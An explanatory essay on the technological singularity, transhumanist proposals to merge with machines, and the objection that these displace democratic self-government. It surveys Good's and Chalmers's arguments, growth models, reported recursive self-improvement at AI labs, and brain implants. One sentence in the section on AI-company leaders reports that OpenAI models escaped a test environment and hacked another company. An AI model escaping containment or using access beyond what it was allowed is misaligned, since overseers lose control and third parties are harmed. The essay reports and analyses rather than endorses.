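# The technological singularity and human-machine merging: the transhumanist case and the objection that they displace human self-government

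## What are the singularity, merging and self-government?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which intelligence greater than human drives technological change, at a speed or in directions that people can no longer foresee or control. Many of the writers who expect it are transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Many also propose merging human minds with machines, through implants, close coupling with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or copying minds onto computers. Critics from the philosophy of technology and democratic theory object that the singularity and merging take decisions away from the people who should make them. For decades the dispute concerned a distant future, but in 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

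### Where the idea came from

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which the usual equations stop giving sensible answers. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to technology in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, about progress so rapid that human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond it. Von Neumann seems to have had in mind more and more ordinary invention.

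Later writers explained the singularity using a mechanism proposed by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers call such a mind a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

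Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used the word "singularity" in a magazine column in 1983 and gave it its lasting form ten years later in a NASA symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, he argued, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through "what if" questions in their heads. By analogy, a mind that ran such simulations far faster than we do would be as far from us as we are from the animals. Vinge thought his fellow novelists had noticed the problem first, because when they tried to extrapolate carefully they hit "an opaque wall across the future" much closer than they had expected.

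### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the term "singularity" had spread widely enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, complained about it. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he distinguished three meanings of the term and gave each a modest and a strong version.

The mildest idea of the singularity is accelerating change. Advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong version, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which a forecaster can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

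Vinge's own idea of the singularity, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, is a limit on prediction. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future differs in kind from anything people have known. The strong version of the claim is that this future is wholly unpredictable, just as a person could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

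Finally, an intelligence explosion is the loop Good described. In the strong version of this idea, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Minds then reach superintelligence before physical limits stop them.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions support one another while the strong ones contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. If machines pass human intelligence before then, the forecast goes beyond Vinge's limit on prediction and assumes a steady pace that Good's loop would break. Evidence for one meaning is therefore weak evidence for the others. The political stakes differ too. A public can plan around steady change, but an explosion might leave it no time to plan. Under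 a strict limit on prediction, it would have time but could not know what it was choosing.

### Transhumanism and its two politics

Transhumanism has a separate and partly older history. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term in a 1957 essay, in which he hoped that the human species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and not merely in scattered individuals. The organised movement took shape in California in the 1980s. Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and More wrote a set of principles in 1990 that described transhumanism as a class of philosophies guiding people towards a "posthuman condition". In 1992 he and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, whose conferences and mailing list introduced many people to these ideas. The Extropians leaned libertarian. They believed that people had the right to alter their own bodies and minds,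 and that free exchange would bring about enhancement better than governments would.

In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which wanted scientists and policymakers to take transhumanism seriously. Its officers worried more than the Extropians had about whether people of every class and country would have access to the technologies. The sociologist James Hughes, for a time its executive director, advocated a social-democratic transhumanism in which elected governments regulate enhancement for safety and make it available to all. The libertarian and left wings fought over the association's direction in 2006, and it ended up closer to the centre-left. The Extropy Institute closed the same year, after its board judged its mission "essentially completed". The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

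This split matters for any charge that transhumanism is hostile to democracy, because libertarian transhumanists want to keep collective decisions out of enhancement, whereas social-democratic transhumanists depend on them. Neither position requires a singularity, since someone can want a longer life and a better memory without expecting machines to surpass human intelligence.

### From Kurzweil to the heads of AI companies

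Kurzweil did the most to join the two histories. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he stood by both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The people building AI systems then took up the futurists' vocabulary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "we are past the event horizon" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*).

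Such statements became more common in 2026, and *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several. Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that they had been operating on that assumption since the start of the year, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said more cautiously that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman made his announcement in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

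It is hard to tell which singularity these people think has arrived. ABC News explained Altman's threshold as the point at which the technology can improve itself, which is Good's loop. According to The Indian Express, Altman described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is accelerating change. According to Kahn, Stripe's commercial evidence was that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year and incorporations through one of its products more than doubled.

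Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest account, in a lecture at the October meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, quoted Vinge and declared that "the singularity is here", but he described AI speeding up science as a whole until people struggle to keep up. He pointed to AI contributions to open problems in mathematics, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. These are signs of acceleration, and perhaps of the early stages of Good's loop, since Clark also said that AI now contributes to its own development. They fall short of what Vinge meant, because for him superhuman intelligence was "the essence", and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Clark also asked his audience of economists and policymakers for foresight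 and restraint. If they can still exercise these, people have not yet passed the point after which they can neither foresee nor direct events.

### Merging is a separate thesis

Whether machines will surpass human intelligence is a separate question from whether people should merge with them. Merging can mean several things. A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer, reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mental organisation from a brain to a computer. Close coupling means relying on AI systems so continuously that person and system work as one unit, which requires no surgery.

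Good's intelligence explosion involves only machines, and it leaves human intelligence "far behind". Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Merging is therefore one of several routes. Vinge liked it, called it intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. He suggested, among other things, having teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but ended up unsure. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

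Kurzweil made merging central to the singularity. According to Kahn, he took over Vinge's term and added that people would transcend their biology and merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Musk and Altman have presented merging as a defence. They have said that people will eventually have to merge with machines, because they see this as the only hope of controlling superintelligent ones. Their argument applies only if superintelligence is coming.

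Merging could also happen without a singularity. A hospital could, for example, offer the link into the brain that Vinge's paper mentions, which would carry 100 bits per second and greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus.

Some critics define the singularity as merging. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) describes it as "the total merger of human consciousness with various forms of technology", which people would undergo to stay relevant once general AI has surpassed them. He attributes the idea to a wish for immortality among futurists and technology executives. That may be a fair objection to Kurzweil, but it does not apply to Good, whose argument includes no promise of longer life, or to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion but does not want an implant. Davis's larger thesis, that companies gain authority over social life through the development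 of general AI, does not depend on his definition and should be judged separately.

The difference also matters to the person affected, because she might be able to refuse an implant but has no comparable way to refuse a superintelligence that somebody else has built.

### What self-government means

Self-government means that people jointly make and contest the rules and powers they live under, and can revise them. A technology can damage one of these three parts without damaging the others.

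One part of self-government is that the people who must obey the laws share in making them as equals and can reconsider them later. This depends on who decides and how, so even a wise law doesn't qualify if it is imposed from outside. Political theorists therefore distinguish legitimacy, the right to rule, from the ability to rule well. Defenders of technocracy, or rule by those with technical expertise, appeal to the quality of the experts' decisions. The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy", which the sociologist A. Aneesh coined, for government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions. Algocracy raises the same question about the right to rule.

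Another part is freedom from domination. A person is dominated when a power she does not control can interfere in her choices, whether or not it ever does. The standard example is the slave of a kindly master, who remains dominated though the master may go years without ordering or hitting him. Under this definition, unaltered humans would be dominated even in the best future Vinge could imagine, where they would receive benign treatment and perhaps "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

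The last part is a person's authorship of her own life, which means she chooses among real options, for reasons she can recognise as hers, in matters that include her own body and mind. Transhumanists have a strong case that they support this part, and the libertarians among them base most of their argument on it. Altman also appealed to it in his July remarks. The Indian Express reports that he contrasted liberty with "AI authoritarianism" and promised to put the technology "in the hands of people". Individual access to a product does not settle whether those people would also have a say in what OpenAI builds, which is a question about joint authorship.

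The parts of self-government can conflict. If a majority votes to ban brain implants, the citizens have made the law together, but they have also limited what each of them may do with her own brain. A permissive market in implants protects that individual choice, but it may leave everyone dependent on the firm that controls the software. The objection that self-government has been displaced is therefore incomplete until the critic says which part has been lost and who or what has taken it over.

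### The five critical claims

Critics of the singularity and of merging make five claims:

- Calling the singularity inevitable is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt, and it removes from public decision something the public could still decide.
- Advocates hold a computational view of society, on which societies are information-processing systems and politics is a problem that such a system could solve, and this view misdescribes what citizens do when they argue and decide together.
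- Rule by machines would lack legitimacy and would leave people dominated, even if a superintelligence governed better than any human government.
- Merging would divide people into the enhanced and the unenhanced, and so undermine the equal standing on which shared citizenship depends.
- A small number of companies already make the decisions that matter about these technologies, and the people who will live with the results cannot hold them to account.

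## Why do advocates expect a singularity, and does the argument hold?

How much these five claims matter depends partly on whether a singularity is likely. Advocates expect one for two separate reasons. Good argued from what an intelligent machine would be able to do, and Kurzweil argues from the history of technology.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

Good's argument starts with a machine that can design better machines than people can. Because people designed this first machine, it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that the first such machine would be built in the twentieth century, a forecast Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

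"Unquestionably" was too strong. Good's reasoning yields a series of improvements but gives no idea of their size, and a series of ever smaller improvements can go on forever without getting very far. The philosopher David Chalmers worked out what else the argument needs. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it roughly as follows:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
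2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to make more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

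Chalmers argued that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Whether human-level AI leads to superhuman AI depends on the method used to build it. Biological reproduction creates intelligent beings, but getting better at conceiving does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into software has a similar limit, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

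The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every 10% gain leads to another 10% gain, intelligence grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred rounds. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never gets much past 21%. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible. He argued that Alan Turing was not much more intelligent than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. This comparison is weak support for a rule about all possible minds, and Chalmers granted that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

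Some critics thought the argument failed at an earlier step. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a post on the website of the think tank IEET, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define his grades of AI. Chalmers did define them in the paper, where he also answered the doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. His argument can instead use any ability that helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, such as programming. If people can build better programmers than themselves, programming ability can grow by Good's loop, whatever intelligence turns out to be. This leaves open whether the abilities people care about would grow too. Chalmers found that more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

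### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's case rests on his law of accelerating returns and does not require a machine that designs better than people do. According to this law, evolutionary processes, in which he includes both biology and technology, speed up because the products of each stage become the tools for making the next. For example, engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and they now design chips on computers. Any single technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. By then engineers have a strong reason to look for a replacement, and the successive S-curves together form one long exponential curve.

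Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* he charted how much calculation a fixed sum could buy, from the punch-card machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount kept growing through every change of technology, and the rate of growth rose. From trends like this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He also plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. The milestones are much weaker evidence than the prices, since people know recent events in more detail and could find shrinking gaps in almost any history.

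Kurzweil arrived at 2029 for human-level AI by comparing the projected power of computers with estimates of the brain's, and allowing time for researchers to learn the brain's methods. He chose 2045 for the singularity because he projected that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

Chalmers objected that hardware trends were a poor guide, because AI lacked the right algorithms and nobody had come close to finding them. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Kurzweil's argument has held up better since 2010 than this objection suggests it should have, because AI improved in large part by using more hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models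 has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even so, an exponential trend that has continued through several changes of technique may not continue through the next one, and calculations per dollar don't measure intelligence.

### The mathematics of an explosion

One equation covers both arguments. Let I stand for capability and t for time in years:

dI/dt = k · I^(1+a)

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k reflects how much money, staff and machinery go into improvement, and a reflects how much existing capability helps or hinders the next improvement. Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, k · I^a.

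When a is zero, the growth rate stays constant, so capability grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. When a is above zero, every gain raises the growth rate, and capability becomes infinite at a finite time, t* = 1/(a · k · I0^a), where I0 is the starting level. When a is below zero, every gain makes the next one harder, so capability keeps growing but falls further and further behind an exponential. For any a other than zero, the solution is I(t) = (I0^(−a) − a · k · t)^(−1/a).

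With k = 0.1 a year and I0 = 1, capability grows like this:

| Returns (a) | After 3 years | After 9 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 10 | Infinite in year 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 35 |
| 0 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 1.32 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

After three years, the top and bottom rows differ by about 8%, so a few years of noisy test scores are unlikely to show which row describes the world. A positive a also doesn't have to mean sudden change, since with a = 0.1 the blow-up comes in year 100. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point before t*, though Chalmers saw little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near physical limits.

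Proportionality gives only exponential growth if each generation of machines takes as long to build as the last. An explosion also requires each generation to take less time. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version from Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the researchers. If the researchers are themselves programs, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. This is growth with a = 1. Kurzweil's law is closer to a = 0 with k rising over time, which can produce very fast growth but no date at which it becomes infinite.

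The dispute is therefore about a, the returns to research effort. The usual graphs of AI progress mix a with k, because AI companies have kept hiring people and buying chips. If progress is steady while the effort behind it triples every year, ideas may well be getting harder to find.

### What the pace of AI shows

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. It used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. After METR revised its tests in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace at about tenfold a year. The post attributes much of this to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and predicts a slowdown once that takes up a sizeable share of spending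 on computing. The speed-up would then be a one-off change in k. METR's graph cannot show whether this is right, because the best models had already reached 16 hours by May 2026, when METR warned that its tasks do not reliably measure anything above that length.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, which leaves more room for scores to rise. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and in September 2026 it reported that the score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows one acceleration followed by linear growth. That month the writer Ramez Naam made the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). On his reading, models' scores had stayed flat on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks.

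Anthropic looked for acceleration in its own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop.) In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version of the report, from which METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the line.

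METR published that review on 5 November alongside a larger study, after spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this conclusion was based on scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that figure substantially uncertain.

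This is the best public evidence so far that Good's loop has begun, but it is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would give rivals a roadmap for going faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that an intelligence explosion is one of the promises of the AI boom.

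The figure of two also depends on the method and the models included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The case for a sustained acceleration relies on internal models that outsiders cannot test.

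Other companies have made similar statements with less evidence. *2027*, from the anonymous newsletter therandomarchivist, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and that OpenAI gave one of its models a "High" rating for self-improvement in November.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Either a positive *a* or a temporary spurt would produce a growth rate that doubles as capability rises. Cunningham and his co-authors, a group of economists and METR researchers, tried to tell these two explanations apart in September, before METR's study came out. They asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed, which in the equation above means that *a* is greater than zero.

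They split the loop into three links and multiplied their strengths. The link from research effort to better algorithms has a strength of about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. The link from better algorithms to more capable AI has a strength of about 6.5, on a scale derived from Epoch's index. Almost nobody has measured the link from more capable AI back to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, this last link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means every extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

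For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, a figure they think is very likely an overestimate. The models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the reported gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. They concluded that the loop could not yet sustain itself but was getting stronger, and noted that Good's inference fails if ideas become harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck.

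The Indian Express reports that by November, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model claimed to be 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If that doubling accompanied a rise of fewer than about four and a half index points, the same calculation would put the loop over the threshold. But this relies too heavily on how productive people feel. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly for its sample size and question framing, and thought it provided little evidence about risk.

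If the staff are roughly right, though, twelvefold productivity has given Anthropic only twofold progress. Linch (2026) argues from this kind of gap in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the twofold figure understates AI's current contribution, because AI speeds up only the research and does not supply more chips or data. That is true, but the same gap is evidence of steep diminishing returns, which count against an explosion.

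### Bottlenecks

Linch says that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million AI programs running around the clock would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

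Progress can also stall on whichever part of the work AI does not help with. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI reduces the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by about half, and can't fall much further until somebody improves the other process. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no amount of intelligence can more than double that.

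Defenders of the intelligence explosion reply that better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data and so partly relieves the shortage. Chalmers argued that designers need not improve a system in small steps, because they can see a more promising design further off and move straight to it. He added that even with diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further acceleration, although thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

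The reply about money is strong in the long run, but it implies that the loop can run only as fast as people build power stations and chip factories. The leaps are possible, but nobody can yet quantify them. METR's finding is stronger evidence, though it covers a single company over a few months, during which the supply of computing kept growing.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to accelerate in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and to progress slowly elsewhere. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks. Chalmers left open which abilities grow together, and that question now looks at least as important as whether the loop exists. A world with superhuman programmers and slow progress in medicine or government would be strange, but its people could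 still foresee and direct much of what happened.

On the evidence up to November 2026, AI is speeding up AI research at at least one company, probably by a lot. It is still unknown whether the returns are high enough for an intelligence explosion, and the people with the best data have published only part of it.

### A forecast is not a recommendation

None of this settles what anyone ought to do. Chalmers argued that people should take an intelligence explosion very seriously, but declined to say whether it would be good or bad. I. J. Good moved from a forecast to a recommendation when he wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. To justify that, he needed to show that people face dangers only such a machine could remove and that they could keep it under control, and a high value of *a* supports neither claim.

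Readers of METR's study disagreed about policy even where they accepted its findings. Full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, according to thezvi, who considers stopping the laboratories one possible response. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, wants laws that keep people in control of AI development but worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead governments to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down while his company was accelerating.

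Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people, or the machines themselves, would not want one. His argument allows for this, because it concludes only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and a decision to stop counts as a defeater. The conclusion would still be true if the public voted against building superintelligence.

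## How are people supposed to merge with machines, and what exists today?

Many people who expect superintelligence and doubt that anyone will vote to stop it recommend merging with it. They use "merging" to mean at least five different things, ranging from talking to a chatbot all day to leaving the body behind, and only the two least ambitious exist today.

### Five proposals

The mildest kind of merging is close coupling, which connects a person to an AI system through the eyes, ears and hands. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman claimed that merging had already begun, and that people might continue it with electrodes or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Close coupling doesn't require a machine to read or stimulate neurons, and the technology is already on sale. But it doesn't guarantee that the person is in charge. Altman's examples were phones that tell people what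 to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. These are examples of people losing control of their lives, so they are a poor argument for merging further.

In The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a university teacher describes asking 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment. Two-thirds raised their hands. This is poor evidence of how common the practice is, because a few widely known heavy users could produce the same result.

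An implanted brain-computer interface connects a machine to neurons, which signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Electrodes in or near the part of the brain that controls movement record the spikes. A program called a decoder, trained on recordings of the person trying to make known movements or say known words, then translates new spikes into cursor movements or speech. These interfaces read information from the brain. Writing information into it requires stimulating neurons so that the person perceives or learns something. Cochlear implants do this for hearing, and in a 2025 trial a retinal implant called PRIMA let people with damaged retinas read letters again. Both devices provide sensory input, but nobody can write a fact or an opinion into a brain, partly because nobody knows in enough detail how a brain stores one.

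Skills may be even harder to copy. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a pianist's skill depends on the shape of her hands, her muscle control and years of hearing and correcting her own mistakes. A pattern of activity copied from her cortex would not fit a student with different hands. Jiang thinks stimulation could help the student learn faster but would not replace practice.

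Kurzweil wants to connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain on which abstract thought depends, to computers in the cloud. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will link the upper levels of the neocortex to additional, artificial levels. He compares this with the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which he says made language and art possible. The link would have to read from and write to vast numbers of neurons at once. The robots don't exist, and neither does a code for the messages between brain and computer. Researchers can decode an attempt to move a hand because they know which movement the person was trying to make. It is much harder to find something to compare the brain activity with when the person has a half-formed abstract idea.

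The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed replacing the brain altogether. In *Mind Children* (1988) he imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to simulate it. The patient can press a button to switch between the real layer and the simulation. Once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Other versions replace neurons one at a time with artificial ones. Either way, the surgeon would have to measure every way each neuron affects its neighbours, and connect the replacement to all the living tissue around it. Nobody can do this for even a small piece of a human brain.

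The simplest form of mind uploading would scan the whole brain at once instead of merging it with a machine gradually. According to The Nation, Altman said in 2016 that he would love this, and he has signed up with a company called Nectome, hoping to be uploaded when he dies. Scanning a brain would be much harder than storing the data. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits for the strength of each. The result is an upper limit of about 60 terabytes (the paper rounds it to 50), which fits on a few hard disks. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a working copy would need much that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as how the connections change as the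 person learns.

### What implants can do in late 2026

The longest record comes from BrainGate, a network of academic trials that began in 2004. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) describes a study that BrainGate researchers published in November on how long their implants last. They reviewed 2,289 recording sessions with 14 people and 20 implants, each a silicon chip with 96 electrodes. Some implants were still recording after 7.3 years. On average, 35.6% of the electrodes picked up individual neurons, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. Of the 14 implants the team tested for decoding movement, 11 gave useful signals throughout, but only three passed 70% accuracy in a comparison with able-bodied people using a mouse.

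The study also found that decoding improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 electrodes to 1,000 would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Patients can therefore gain a lot from a modest device, but anyone hoping to reach a superhuman connection by adding electrodes would need about ten times as many for each further gain of the same size.

Neuralink, which Musk co-founded, uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the cortex. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023). Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports 21 participants in January 2026, and Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) reports more than 30 by November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just allowed the company to start a pivotal trial,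 the larger study it requires before it will consider a device for sale. The FDA has not approved the implant.

Neuralink's participants control computers, phones and robotic arms, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their ten fingers. In a separate trial for people who cannot speak, one man makes phone calls in a generated voice. Tesla Mag reports that he can also start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. This is the closest anyone has come to the merging Musk describes, though people who can use their hands can start the same kind of agent by typing, without an implant.

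Setbacks are common with brain implants. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that several electrode threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first patient within weeks of his surgery in 2024. He lost control of his computer cursor until engineers changed the software. Synchron, a rival in New York, avoids open brain surgery by passing a mesh tube up the jugular vein to rest against the motor cortex. Ten volunteers received the first version and used it to send messages, shop online and control an iPad. Synchron has paused the trial of its second version, which has fewer electrodes, because of a cable fault.

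Paradromics, a company in Texas, completed its first long-term human implant in June 2026. The patient, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, has since used decoded speech to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The company's evidence that the hardware lasts is its report of more than four years of stable recording in two sheep (Paradromics, 2026).

Chinese teams were running human trials by 2025. Three patients had received Beinao-1, an implant from a research institute in Beijing that lies on the surface of the brain. In Shanghai, surgeons working with the company StairMed put an implant in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he later played chess and racing games on a computer. Tsinghua University's NEO implant uses only eight electrodes, placed on the membrane outside the brain. It lets paralysed people grasp objects with a robotic glove.

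Altman's company, Merge Labs, was worth $850 million before it had fully launched, The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* reported in August 2025. OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026, according to the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026). Merge Labs hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. At its launch, it described a research programme and had no device in patients.

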